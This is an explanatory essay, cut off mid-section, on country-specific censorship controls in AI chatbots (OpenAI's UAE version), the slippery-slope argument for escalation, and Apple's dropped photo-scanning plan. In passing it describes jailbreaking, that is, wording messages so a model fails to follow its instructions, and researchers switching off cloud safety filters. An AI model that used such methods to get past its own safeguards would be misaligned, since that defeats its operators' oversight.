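# Country-specific controls in AI systems and the escalation of government censorship demands

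## What country-specific AI controls are and why they raise a concern

A country-specific control makes an AI service behave differently for a given country. It can be a filter that blocks certain answers, an instruction the model receives before each conversation, or a separate version of the model with extra training. Search engines and social media companies have used similar controls for about two decades, mostly to hide a page or post from people in countries where it is illegal. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now face the same kinds of demand. Critics worry that a control built for one narrow purpose will later be used for broader ones.

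Country-specific controls are a form of localization, which means adapting an AI system to a country's language, culture, law or politics. Much localization is uncontroversial, which is part of why the subject gets confusing.

### OpenAI's localization programme and the UAE

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began a program called OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2025) offered to help partner governments build data centers and promised "customized ChatGPT to citizens", localized in language and culture. It did not say how far the customization would go. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published on 6 February, the company explained that a localized system should speak the local language, respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". The one pilot it named was a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia,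 built around local curricula and teaching methods. It said it was exploring pilots with other, unnamed countries. It also made commitments, including that localization would not change the facts presented to users of its consumer products.

A much more worrying example came out the same day. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Albergotti (2026) reported for the news site Semafor that OpenAI was building a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates with G42, an AI conglomerate whose chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser.

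OpenAI officials confirmed to Semafor only that there is a project to make a fine-tuned version for the UAE government's own use. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of examples to change how it behaves.) People whom Albergotti did not name said the version would accommodate the country's political outlook and speech restrictions as well as its language. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This is a secondhand account of what the customer hoped for, and the parties were still working out the product's details.

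According to Albergotti, the separate, global version of ChatGPT stays available in the UAE and works much as it does elsewhere, except where Emirati law prohibits certain content. In those cases, OpenAI plans to adapt ChatGPT and tell the user that a restriction applies. Albergotti gives the hypothetical example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user asking about gay rights might get a message that the request violates local law.

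The two products differ a lot in reach. The government version would serve officials, while the global one serves more or less everybody else. In Gulf News' *80% of young adults use ChatGPT weekly, OpenAI executive says* (2026), OpenAI's regional policy lead Rod Solaimani said nearly 80% of UAE residents aged 18 to 34 use ChatGPT weekly. That is a company executive's figure, given in an interview, but even half that share would be a large audience.

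News since February has mostly concerned servers and contracts. In August 2026, according to Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» توفر حلول «استضافة الاستدلال» في الإمارات*, OpenAI began to offer business, education and developer customers in the UAE the option to have their requests processed only on chips inside the country. This changes where the model runs but doesn't determine the content of its answers. On 2 November, OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) describes two of them: a scheme to turn regulations into a form that AI systems can use when helping officials check permits, and a five-year deal with the G42 subsidiary Inception42 to spread OpenAI's Frontier platform across government, business and education. The other two cover the state oil company ADNOC and investment analysis at the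 sovereign investor Mubadala. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* points out that the government scheme so far consists of a single pilot, on food imports.

None of that coverage mentions a politically tuned chatbot, and the November announcements neither confirm nor refute the claim about the monarchy's line. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* repeats Semafor's account without adding a second source, so the claim still rests on Albergotti's unnamed sources.

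The financial ties are better documented. Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI signed the November deals while seeking billions of dollars from Emirati state investors. One Abu Dhabi fund, MGX, had already bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. The UAE is therefore a regulator, a large customer and a potential source of capital at once, which gives it more leverage than most governments have over a foreign software company, though this doesn't show that anyone paid OpenAI to follow a political line.

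### Three things that "localization" can mean

OpenAI's description of localization covers language, law and values in one sentence. It helps to pull these apart.

The first meaning covers language and local knowledge, such as the Gulf dialect of Arabic or the Estonian school curriculum. Adding these makes the system more useful without taking anything away from the user.

Another is compliance with a specific law. The user loses something, but people can at least read the law, argue about it and perhaps challenge it in court. The severity of the loss depends on the law. Computer Weekly cites Human Rights Watch's finding that the UAE has jailed scores of people under laws it uses to silence journalists, dissidents and government critics. A chatbot that follows such laws is "compliant" in the same sense as one that follows a German ban on Nazi symbols, so the word obscures how much users lose.

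The last kind is adopting a government's political line, which can happen without a statute requiring it. The system answers the question, but its answer leans toward the government's account. This kind is the hardest for users to notice because nothing is visibly missing.

In practice, it can be hard to distinguish local knowledge from government control. A national history syllabus is local knowledge, but it may also present the government's official view. The training technique doesn't distinguish them either, since the same fine-tuning that teaches a model a dialect can teach it to be respectful about a royal family.

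Local hosting is different from country-specific controls, since a data center in Abu Dhabi can run an unaltered model, but companies often sell the two together. Stanford HAI's *Sovereignty for Sale* describes a market in "sovereign AI" in which large American firms adapt products for government buyers around the world and smaller firms build for their home countries. Hosting and customization can also be related. When OpenAI launched its country programme, it listed easier customization among the benefits of in-country data centers.

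### The parts of a control

Albergotti describes a hypothetical user who asks about gay rights in a country that bans promoting them. Four things must be in place for that user to see the message about local law.

The service needs a way to tell where the user is. It would usually use the internet address, the country on the account or the billing details. For a government version, the contract can be enough, since only that customer's staff log in. Internet addresses are the least reliable of these, because anyone with a VPN (software that routes traffic through another country) can appear to be elsewhere.

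To apply a country-specific control, the software needs a rule for how to handle a given topic in that country. The rule may come from a statute, a court order, or a phone call from a ministry, and the software works the same way in each case.

It needs a point of enforcement, a place in the system where the rule takes effect. A language model offers several.

A country-specific control should also include a notice to the user. The notice is the only part the control can work without, so a company or government can quietly drop it. The Oversight Board, an expert body that reviews Meta's content decisions, says in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) that the notice should tell users whether a law, a company policy, a formal government request or informal pressure affected the answer, and name the jurisdiction and the restriction. A chatbot's own explanation is no substitute. The Board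 found that models cited general policies against criticizing named leaders, then wrote the same criticism of leaders of other countries.

### Where a developer can enforce a rule

The enforcement points differ in how easily the developer can change the rule and how precisely the rule is limited to one country.

**Training data.** A developer can choose which texts a model learns from. Changing that choice later means training the model again, which is far too expensive to do for each country with a leading model. The effect is also impossible to confine, because one base model may underlie a bank's customer service tool, a coding assistant and a creative writing app. The Oversight Board notes that the firms building those products may find a restriction at this level very hard to undo.

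**Fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning costs much less. Albergotti reports that OpenAI is taking this route and describes it as adding new layers to the existing model. If the developer keeps the fine-tuned version separate, it can control exactly who gets it, but it has less precise control over how that version behaves. Fine-tuning shifts tendencies, so a model trained to be deferential about one government might become a bit more deferential about others, and the developer has to test for that. Each new rule also requires new examples and another round of training. If the developer fine-tunes the shared model instead of a copy, the changes affect users everywhere.

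**Standing instructions**, often called a system prompt, are text that the model receives before the user's message. Changing them only requires editing that text. A service can insert different instructions for each country, so confining a control to one country depends on how accurately the service detects users' locations. These controls are not fully reliable, because a model's output varies and users can sometimes word their messages so that the model fails to follow the instructions, a practice known as jailbreaking.

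**Filters on input and output.** A filter is a separate program, often a small model of its own, that checks the question before it reaches the main model or the answer before it reaches the user. When the Oversight Board's researchers tested models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, they were able to switch off the extra safety filters and query the models directly. Adding a name to a blocklist takes almost no work, but training a filter to recognize something like satire of a ruling family takes more, because someone has to collect and label examples. Like standing instructions, filters can apply to one country only.

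A developer can switch off image generation, web search or the entire service in a country. This takes one setting and targets the country precisely, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of content, so it blocks recipe requests as well as political cartoons.

Geo-blocking means withholding content or a function from users who appear to be in a given country, and only some of these methods can do it. The Oversight Board counts it among the less restrictive ways to obey a restrictive law, because people elsewhere keep their access. Standing instructions, filters and feature switches are the best methods for confining a control to one country, but they are also the easiest to extend to other topics. A developer that wants to keep a restriction out of other countries will therefore tend to choose methods that make further restrictions easier to add.

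None of these methods works on a freely downloadable model that someone runs on their own computer. Albergotti describes this as a commercial risk for OpenAI, because its users in heavily censored countries might switch to one.

### Four directions of escalation

Escalation is the later widening of a control, which can happen in four ways. The examples here are hypothetical extensions of the UAE case.

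A filter can be expanded to cover more topics. For example, a filter that withholds content about gay rights later withholds criticism of the ruling family too, while the users and the software stay the same.

*More countries.* The version built for one government becomes the template for the next, and there would be many candidates. OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase of its country programme, and in *Introducing Stargate UAE*, about its data-center project there, it hoped that the UAE would be the first of many partners.

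The controls can reach more users, as when a chatbot tuned for ministries spreads to state universities, then to schools, then to the public. This matters even if the rules stay the same, because a teenager who gets the government's line from a homework helper is in a different position from an official who gets it from a government tool.

Escalation can add a new function to an existing control. For example, a filter that detects forbidden questions in order to refuse them might start to record who asked. The detection step is the same, but the user could then face a visit from the police instead of only being refused an answer.

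Spillover is a different problem, although from outside it can look like the second or third of these. It occurs when a restriction rooted in one country's law or politics affects users elsewhere, and it can happen without a government request. When the Oversight Board tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro from an Australian internet address, the model declined to make a protest flyer against the King of Thailand and cited Thai laws against insulting the monarchy. The Board could not determine whether training data, deliberate restrictions or something else caused results like this.

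### The argument and two replies

Critics argue that a company that has never built such a control can tell a government that it has no way to comply, but once it has built one, the government is asking for something the company can already do and can press for it to cover more topics, people and places. Critics made the same case against Apple's 2021 plan to check photos on users' own phones for child abuse images. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations makes a broader complaint about such partnerships in The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”*: where a government doesn't protect free expression, supplying it with AI helps it "consolidate control over civil and political rights". One reply is that the controls already exist because the law requires them. Albergotti notes that Facebook, Google and Apple have long had to censor material to operate in some countries, so a chatbot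 that does the same gives governments little new. The other reply is that a developer who refuses loses access to the country's users, and a more obliging rival takes its place. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* identified OpenAI's willingness to customize ChatGPT as an important factor for countries choosing between American and Chinese systems. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, goes further in WIRED's *'Sovereign AI' Has Become a New Front in the US-China Tech War*, arguing that working with non-democratic governments can help them liberalize. He calls this a bet that "engagement is better than containment" and adds, "Sometimes that works, and sometimes it hasn't."

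## How building a control could lead to wider demands

The critics' claim is a prediction about how governments and companies will behave, and several separate things have to be true for it to hold. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Before a company builds a control, the work involved gives the company a real reason to refuse and gives governments a reason not to bother asking.
2. Once the control exists, extending it to another topic, country, group of users or function costs much less than building it did.
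3. Some governments want those extensions and will ask for them when they expect to get them.
4. The company will agree to at least some of these requests.
5. The governments would have obtained less if the company had never built the control.

If all five premises hold, building a narrow control makes wider restrictions more likely. All five are empirical, so evidence could in principle settle them. The conclusion that the company should refuse to build the control requires a sixth premise, that the added risk outweighs whatever good the control does. This sixth premise is partly a value judgement.

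Premise 3 is the easiest to support, because some governments already want more filtering. In the Apple dispute, the digital rights group EFF pointed to India's 2021 internet rules, which direct platforms to try to find forbidden material with automated tools, and to an Indonesian regulation covering anything that creates "community anxiety".

Premises 1 and 4 rest on a distinction that Stratechery's *Apple’s Mistake* draws between capability and policy. When US authorities wanted help breaking into an iPhone in the 2016 San Bernardino case, one of Apple's best arguments was that it didn't have the means. Once a company has the means, only its own policy stops it from using them. EFF similarly wrote that a promise that Apple "will not" give in is much weaker than a statement that it "cannot".

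A company that says it cannot comply usually means that it would have to build something first. Apple, for example, employed plenty of people who could have written the software. The amount of work may be large or trivial, depending on the product, so it makes more sense to treat inability as a matter of degree.

Premise 5 could be false even if the other premises are true, and the argument would then fail. Testing it means asking what the government would have demanded and obtained if the company had not built the control. If the government would have forced the company to build the broad version from scratch, refusing to build the narrow one would not have protected anyone.

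### Volokh's mechanisms

The claim that building a control could lead to wider demands is a slippery slope argument. Such arguments have a bad reputation, mostly because the people who make them rarely explain how one step leads to the next. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) tried to explain this in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*. He counts as a slippery slope any case where a decision you might like materially raises the probability that other people will later make a decision you oppose, even if the second decision doesn't follow logically from the first. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) similarly requires only that the first step make the next more likely, not inevitable.

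The words "other people" matter in Volokh's definition because the people who decide later are not the people who decide now. This is his reply to the common argument that if we can stop now, we can also stop later. The engineers who approve a filter for one statute may draw a sensible line, but a different chief executive, facing a different ministry, decides whether to keep that line.

Building part of a system can lower the cost of adding the rest. Volokh gives the example of police cameras on street lamps. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60% want cameras with both. Suppose also that 30% of the second and third groups would vote no because of the expense. A proposal for the full system fails with 42% of the vote (70% of 60%). A proposal for plain cameras passes with 56%, because the moderates in the second group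 who accept the expense add another 14%. A few years later, with the cameras already up, somebody proposes adding the other features at no extra cost. Expense is no longer an objection, so the full system passes with 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance and the moderates get the outcome they like least.

A first step can lower the cost of later ones by providing more than equipment. Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal power it provides. A developer that has built a chatbot for one ministry already has a contract template, a set of test questions and employees who know how to turn an official's complaint into training examples, all of which make the next deal cheaper.

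Sometimes the first step changes what the law permits. Volokh argues that a register of gun owners could give police probable cause to search those owners' homes if the government later banned guns, whereas searching every house in the country would be unconstitutional. For technology companies, the closest parallel is a law that takes feasibility into account. EFF notes that Britain's Investigatory Powers Act requires the minister to consider whether a company can technically comply with a notice, so a company that already has the capability loses infeasibility as a legal argument as well as a practical one.

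Legalizing something can change people's attitudes toward it, because they often take legality as evidence that it is acceptable. Volokh thinks this can be reasonable when they don't have time to study the question. When Congress debated tracking internet use after the September 11 attacks, both sides mostly took for granted a Supreme Court decision from about twenty years earlier that let police record the phone numbers a person dialed. They argued about whether web addresses were similar to phone numbers, and few asked whether the decision was right.

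Volokh conjectures that this works best on complicated subjects where most people have no firm opinion. Country-specific chatbot controls fit that description well. He adds that people may remember a broader justification than the original one. A company might adopt a control because "we follow published statutes", and a few years later even its own staff might remember the reason as "we do what the local government wants".

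**Tolerance of small changes.** People have limited time, so they ignore changes that look minor, and Volokh points out that journalists have little interest in covering the sixth or seventh step in a series. They would report the launch of a censored chatbot, but probably not the addition of one more name to its blocklist, even if the list had grown tenfold by then.

**Equal treatment.** Some people prefer either of two extremes to a compromise that seems unfair. In Volokh's example, voters reject school vouchers that cover religious schools, then accept vouchers for secular schools only, then extend them to religious schools because leaving those out looks like discrimination. Governments can similarly complain that a company did something for another government that it won't do for them. EFF predicted that states with poor human rights records would insist that they were no different from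 democracies and that, if Apple gave any state access under its local law, it owed them at least the same terms.

I would expect ministries to use this as a bargaining tactic whether or not they feel slighted.

 OpenAI's stated aim of respecting local laws gives them an opening, since it names no country whose laws count for less.

Two more of Volokh's mechanisms apply here. The first is that a weakly enforced rule creates pressure for a stricter one. He once wrote in favor of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights, and readers pointed out that drivers might hide their faces with floppy hats and sunglasses, which would lead to calls to fine the car's owner instead. Chatbot users who get around a filter with a VPN or clever wording could similarly prompt calls for identity checks or logs of who asked what. The second mechanism is momentum. Legislators treat a movement's last victory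 as evidence of its strength, and a ministry that sees a company give in to a neighboring country has evidence that the company yields to pressure.

Volokh wrote about voters, legislators and judges, mostly within one country, so his article can't be used to estimate how often slippage happens when a company deals with many governments. It does show that premise 5 can be true without anyone being careless or dishonest.

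### A simple cost model

The numbers below are an illustration and don't estimate any real company's costs.

Suppose a company complies with a demand when

B + R < p × V

where B is the cost of building the control, R is the reputational cost of using it for this government, p is the chance that refusal leads to market exclusion, and V is what the market is worth to the company. The right-hand side is the expected loss from refusing, or the size of the threat. A 40% chance of losing a market worth 200 is a threat of 80.

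Let B be 30 and R be 10. Complying from scratch then costs 40, but once the company has built the control, B drops out and complying costs only 10. Three states make demands:

| Threat (p × V) | No control yet (cost 40) | Control exists (cost 10) | Control exists and precedent cuts R to 4 (cost 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| 20 | Refuses | Complies | Complies |
| 5 | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |

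The first state gets the censorship it demands whether or not a country-specific control already exists, because it applies enough pressure to make the developer build one. The second state doesn't apply that much pressure, so it gets what it demands only if the developer has already built the control for the first state.

The third state is too weak to win even then. But R may not stay at 10. The first time a company censors for a government, it makes headlines and employees may resign, but the fifth time may get little coverage. If precedent cuts R to 4, a threat of 5 is enough. Changed attitudes, tolerance of small changes and the claim to equal treatment would all affect R, while Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism would affect B.

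Building the control changes the outcome only for states whose threat lies between R and B + R (10 to 40 in this example). The width of this range is B, so the overall effect depends on how expensive the control was to build and how many governments fall within the range.

Real threats vary roughly as the right-hand side suggests. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) compared how India and Thailand pressure social media platforms over political content. It found that India's government had more leverage because of its large market, which raises V, and its sweeping legal powers over the companies, which raise p. A government can also raise p without passing a law. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) describes officials who get what they want by warning companies of new or stricter rules, often in private.

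*Impact of Market Structure on Regulatory Compliance* (Liu, 2021) compares three Chinese live-streaming platforms that already had working keyword filters, so complying with a new request meant adding words to a list. It uses data from the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that decrypted the platforms' blacklists and downloaded updates every hour from February 2015 to August 2017. The platforms still behaved differently across 30 unexpected events, such as the 2015 explosions in Tianjin, with the largest blocking more keywords on average and usually doing so sooner.

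Liu explains this with a political penalty that grows with a platform's size, which fits the role of the threat in the simple model. Unlike the simple model, Liu's also lets users who dislike censorship switch to a rival. When competitors comply, a platform that delays can pick up their users, which gives it a reason to hold out. These were domestic Chinese companies under direct state pressure, and an American developer has the extra option of leaving the market. Still, the result suggests that an existing filter does not by itself determine what happens.

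The simple model also leaves out the company's foresight. Suppose weaker states make threats only when they expect to win. If the company gives in to the first state, it then loses 40 immediately and another 10 for each second-tier state that follows. With five followers it loses 90 in total, compared with 80 for refusing the first state. A company that expects these later demands therefore has a selfish reason to refuse the first one, even though that demand looks worth accepting on its own. According to Stratechery, Apple argued partly along these lines in the San Bernardino case, saying that building the capability would expose it to many less pressing requests.

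### The replies, in the same terms

The reply that controls already exist implies that somebody has already paid B. If so, using the control once more adds little new capability. When Twitter introduced country-level blocking in 2012, Rebecca MacKinnon of the bloggers' network Global Voices Online said in *Twitter censorship rouses global furor* (2012) that some other major social networks already filtered content by location in a similar way.

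The strength of the reply depends on how closely the old control matches the new demand. A tool that hides a post from one country, for example, does not let a company make a chatbot defer to a royal family. Assessing the reply therefore requires knowing whether the company can already do the specific thing a government wants, and for which topics, countries and users.

For AI systems, a related reply may be stronger: B, the cost of building the control, was never large. Developers already train their models to refuse some requests, and adding a country's rule to the standing instructions takes a few lines of text. If B is 2 instead of 30, complying from scratch costs 12, so a state with a threat of 20 wins whether or not the company has already built the control. Having built it changes the outcome only for states whose threats fall between 10 and 12.

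For simple controls, that weakens the capability argument but not the argument from precedent. With B near zero, R is almost the only obstacle to a weak government's demand, so anything that lowers R matters more. Critics of AI localization who adopt the Apple argument unchanged, including its emphasis on what the company is technically able to do, may be relying on the weaker of their two arguments.

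B isn't near zero for every control, though. A fine-tuned version like the one Albergotti describes for the UAE government takes more work to build and update, so a company that has built one may still refuse to extend it because of the effort.

The reply about market loss corresponds to the first row of the table. When the threat is 80, declining to build the control in advance doesn't prevent compliance, because the company will build it as soon as the state asks. The company may even build it before the state asks. Stratechery suspected that the main reason for Apple's scanning plan was pending British and European bills requiring companies to look for child abuse images. If that guess is right, the plan was partly an early response to government demands rather than a cause of them.

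A company could accept the loss of 80 and leave. The company in the model cares only about the listed costs, but some companies will accept losses to keep to their principles. A critic who relies on this, however, is asking the company to bear a large loss, which is a much bigger request than asking it not to write some software.

### When a narrow control replaces something worse

The alternative to a narrow control might be a total block of the service or worldwide removal of the content, rather than the absence of control assumed so far. Because of this substitution effect, a narrow control can be better for users even if it later grows.

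In January 2012, for example, Twitter gained the ability to hide a post in one country only. Previously, according to Index on Censorship's *Twitter to restrict tweets in specific countries*, it had to take a post down globally if it acted on a government's request. Twitter (2012) said that it had not yet used the ability, and that it would try to tell affected users and clearly mark withheld posts. Nieman Lab summarized the defenders' argument that Twitter could either refuse a government's demands and be blocked in the whole country, or comply as narrowly and openly as possible. Critics worried that the change might bring more pressure to censor.

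Both sides could be right under the cost model. Suppose deleting a post worldwide does 50 units of harm to a platform's reputation, since it angers users everywhere, while hiding it in one country does 10. Without the country-level tool, a state that threatens 80 units of harm gets the post deleted worldwide, and a state that threatens 20 gets nothing. With the tool, both states get the post hidden at home. Users outside the first state can then still see the post it targeted, but users in the second state lose access to the post theirs targeted.

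Whether a narrow control is better for users than risking a total block depends on how likely the block was. Suppose a block would do 100 units of harm to a country's users and a narrow control would do 5. If the control prevents the block, users are better off on average when the chance of a block would otherwise have been above 5%. If the control later expands and does 15 units of harm, that threshold rises to 15%. This calculation assumes that all content matters equally, which may understate the control's harm, because the few answers a government wants to remove may be the ones that matter most in an election.

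Wikipedia provides a rare test of how governments respond when they can't censor selectively. After it encrypted its whole site in June 2015, censors could no longer block individual pages and had to either block a whole language edition or block nothing. Clark, Faris and Jones (2017), in *Analyzing Accessibility of Wikipedia Projects Around the World*, found relatively little censorship in June 2016, with China probably blocking the Chinese edition and Thailand and Uzbekistan probably interfering now and then with particular editions. Silicon UK's *Wikipedia Encryption ‘Has Decreased Censorship’ Thanks To HTTPS* reports that the study found less censorship overall than before the switch. Most governments seem to have been unwilling to block a whole edition to suppress a few articles.

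In April 2017 Turkey blocked all of Wikipedia because it could not block just the entries saying that Turkey had sponsored terrorist organizations, or persuade Wikipedia to remove them. Harvard Law School's *New Berkman Klein Center study examines global internet censorship* notes that this cut the population off from 290,000 Turkish-language entries. OONI's *China is now blocking all language editions of Wikipedia* documented that China later extended its own Wikipedia block to every language edition.

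Removing the narrow option seems to have helped readers in many countries and badly hurt readers in a few. Clark told Harvard Magazine that censorship changed for multiple reasons, so encryption doesn't explain all of the improvement. Wikipedia is an unusual case because it sells no advertising or subscriptions, so it loses readers but little revenue when it is blocked. A company with a sales office in Istanbul would have had more reason to look for a compromise.

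Changing a chatbot's shared model is the equivalent of removing content worldwide. A developer that cannot apply a rule in just one country might satisfy a powerful government by retraining the model for everyone, which would be worse for most users than a local filter.

### Evidence that could tell these accounts apart

It is usually hard to tell whether a narrow control caused the wider one that followed. Volokh considered filling his article with case studies of such sequences but gave up for this reason. Gun registration came before confiscation in England, New York City and Australia, and he thinks it probably made confiscation easier, but he concedes that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it. For the same reason, a timeline of a growing blocklist would not be enough to show that the earlier blocks led to the later ones.

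It would be more informative to compare two companies with similar services that face the same government in the same year, where only one has a country-level control. If the government demands more from the company with the control and gets more, that would support the capability argument. If both companies receive the same demands and comply at the same rate, the control probably made little difference, either because B was small or because the threat was large.

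If building a control makes later demands easier to meet, wider controls should spread to countries with moderate leverage after a more powerful country has forced the company to build one. If only the largest markets get wider controls, government threats explain the expansion. If narrow controls replace total blocks, blocks should become rarer where companies offer the narrow option, particularly in countries that had blocked similar services before.

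Documents can show how a control led to wider demands. A refusal letter that cites engineering work supports premise 1, and a ministry that cites another country's arrangement is making the equal-treatment claim. An internal memo recording that nobody noticed the last three additions would be good evidence for Volokh's point about small changes, though a company is unlikely to publish it.

Even with good records, it would be hard to tell whether a control led to more demands. The companies that build controls early may be the ones that expected government demands, and so would have faced more of them than their rivals anyway. A government that is becoming more repressive will also demand more from every company, which can look like escalation caused by the control.

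The other problem is missing data. Private threats of the kind Álvarez Ugarte describes leave little public trace, and there is no trace at all when a ministry makes no demand because it knows the company has no way to comply. Refusing to build the control worked in those cases, so a count of recorded demands will tend to understate how often refusing works.

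## The dispute over Apple's photo scanning

On 5 August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as users uploaded them to iCloud, its online storage service. Critics predicted that governments would soon want the phones to look for other things. Apple paused the plan, dropped it in December 2022, and later gave a reason similar to the critics' objection.

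The technique is called client-side scanning: checking content on the user's own device against a list or classifier before it is encrypted or uploaded.

### How the system would have worked

Apple (2021) laid out the design in a threat-model review, a document that goes through the ways someone might abuse a system and what would stop them. The process ran like this:

1. Child-safety organizations turn each known abuse image into a hash, a short number that works like a fingerprint. The main American one is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Apple can't legally hold the images, so it receives only the numbers.
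2. Apple keeps only the hashes that at least two organizations under different governments have submitted. It encrypts this list and ships it inside the operating system, with the same list for every user in the world.
3. When a user uploads a photo to iCloud, the phone computes the photo's hash and compares it with the list. Encryption hides the result even from the phone. The phone packs the hidden result and a low-resolution copy of the photo into a "safety voucher" and uploads that too.
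4. Apple's servers can open vouchers only once an account passes a threshold, initially 30 matches, and then only the vouchers that match.
5. A second, different hash checks the opened copies, and then an Apple employee looks at them. If they show child abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to NCMEC, which works with the police.

The hash function, NeuralHash, gives a resized or cropped copy the same number as the original, but it doesn't recognize what a picture shows. Daring Fireball's *Apple’s New ‘Child Safety’ Initiatives, and the Slippery Slope* (2021), by the Apple commentator John Gruber, explains that two people's photos of the same car should get different numbers. A parent's bath-time photo is therefore no more likely to match the list than a photo of a sunset.

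Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. It then assumed a much worse rate, one in a million, and set a threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. At that assumed rate, if errors are independent, an account would need roughly six million photos before the chance of 30 false matches reached even one in a trillion. But the threshold protects only against chance errors. It does little against a government that has added its own images to the list, because someone who collects political cartoons could easily own 30 of those images.

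Apple announced a separate feature for its Messages app on the same day. It used a classifier, a program trained to recognize a kind of image, including images nobody has cataloged. The feature would blur sexually explicit pictures on children's accounts and warn the child. Parents had to turn it on, and parents of children under 13 could choose to get a notification if the child went ahead anyway. The feature would not report anything to Apple or the police.

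Apple's FAQ, *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), stresses that the two features use different technology. Many people still conflated them. The title of Schneier on Security's *Apple Adds a Backdoor to iMessage and iCloud Storage* (2021) presents them as a single problem, and the EFF essay from which critics took some of their best lines is mostly about Messages.

### The critics' case

EFF argued that Apple had built infrastructure that was far too easy to redirect. Apple could train the classifier on more kinds of image, apply the photo hash matching to messages, or change a setting so that scanning covered everyone's account, not only children's. A government that bans homosexuality might ask for a classifier that spots LGBTQ+ content. Because none of these changes requires a new invention, EFF thought Apple could no longer answer such demands with "cannot", only with the weaker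 "will not". EFF also quoted Apple's earlier warning to the Australian government that officials might compel companies to install software or modify a service.

Two of EFF's three changes concern the Messages classifier, so they don't show that the photo system was equally easy to redirect. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, challenged the photo system directly by asking what would happen when China announced its own version of NCMEC, with a list that included memes the government considered illegal. Apple had already put Chinese users' iCloud data, along with the encryption keys, on a state-owned company's servers.

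Apple pointed out that users could avoid the check by turning off iCloud Photos. Thompson replied that this was also just a policy, because the phone would still have the capability and its owner couldn't remove it. He would have preferred Apple to scan photos on its own servers, as Facebook did, because people expect a company to police its own property but expect their phone to belong to them. NetFamilyNews quotes a follow-up in which he said he "absolutely" believed Apple's promise to refuse "as far as the United States is concerned".

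That October, fourteen security researchers made the most detailed technical case against the scanning in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They argued that governments can order a company to search for more than the target it announced, and that the EU, Britain and Australia already had laws that would let them retarget an existing scanner. A government looking for dissidents might only need to add pictures of protest figures to the list of images the scanner looks for. The public would struggle to notice, because nobody can publish a collection of child abuse images for outsiders to check.

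They also described a subtler method. An attacker alters a real abuse image until its hash equals that of an innocent picture, such as a photo of the Tiananmen protests, and gets a child-safety organization to list it. The organization has every reason to accept the image because it does show abuse, but the protest photo now matches too. A second organization could make the same mistake in good faith. The method was technically realistic. Within 48 hours of the publication of NeuralHash's code, anonymous programmers had made innocent images that matched chosen hashes. *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (2023) later showed that whoever supplies the hashing algorithm could hide face recognition for particular people inside it.

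Abelson and colleagues cited Green Dam, software that China ordered installed on new PCs in 2009, as a real deployment. Its promoters advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. Green Dam shows that a scanner on people's own computers can serve political censorship. It's weaker evidence of escalation, because the state imposed the software itself rather than pressing a reluctant company to widen a narrow tool.

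### Apple's promise and its safeguards

Apple's most direct answer was that it would refuse. Erik Neuenschwander, then its chief privacy engineer, told The New York Times how Apple would respond to governments that wanted other uses: "We will inform them that we did not build the thing they’re thinking of". This was a little stronger than a promise to refuse, because he was claiming that a wider scanner would be a different system that Apple would still have to build.

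Apple's written answers changed in the same way. In the first version, which Nick Heer quotes in Pixel Envy's *Capability and Policy in Apple’s Child Safety Efforts*, Apple said it would refuse any demand to add other images. In a revised version, it added that it had designed the system to prevent such additions.

In its threat-model review, Apple assumed that somebody might add other images to an organization's list, by mistake or under coercion. If the US government pressured NCMEC into adding a political cartoon, Apple would discard the cartoon's hash unless an organization in another country had also listed it. Even if one had, an account would need 30 matches before Apple could see anything. A reviewer would then look at the copies, see cartoons and file no report. Reviewers wouldn't know which images were on the list, since their only job was to confirm that the pictures showed child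 abuse. To get an account reported for such images, a government would therefore need help from two organizations under different governments and from Apple's reviewers.

The single worldwide list was supposed to stop Apple from quietly giving one country a different one. Apple would publish a number that changes if anyone alters the list, and users could compare it with the number on their phones. In MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Acknowledges Confusion Around Apple Child Safety Features* (2021), Federighi, Apple's head of software, says this kind of openness is an advantage of scanning on the phone, because security researchers can inspect the phone's software and would spot any attempt to widen the search.

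These measures would seriously hinder a secret change but do much less to stop an open demand. Abelson and colleagues objected that the two-country rule works only while Apple is willing and able to enforce it, and noted that Apple had recently removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store under government pressure. They also asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same hashes. It would have to accept them or change its definition of a separate jurisdiction.

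Expanding abroad could make this worse. If any two organizations are enough, going from two organizations to ten raises the number of pairs that could collude from one to 45. Apple could avoid this by choosing its partners carefully, but users would then be relying on Apple's policy again.

Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* lists the features as available in the US, so the worldwide list didn't mean worldwide scanning. Apple could evidently decide country by country where the system ran, even though it had limited its own control over what the system looked for.

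### The defenders

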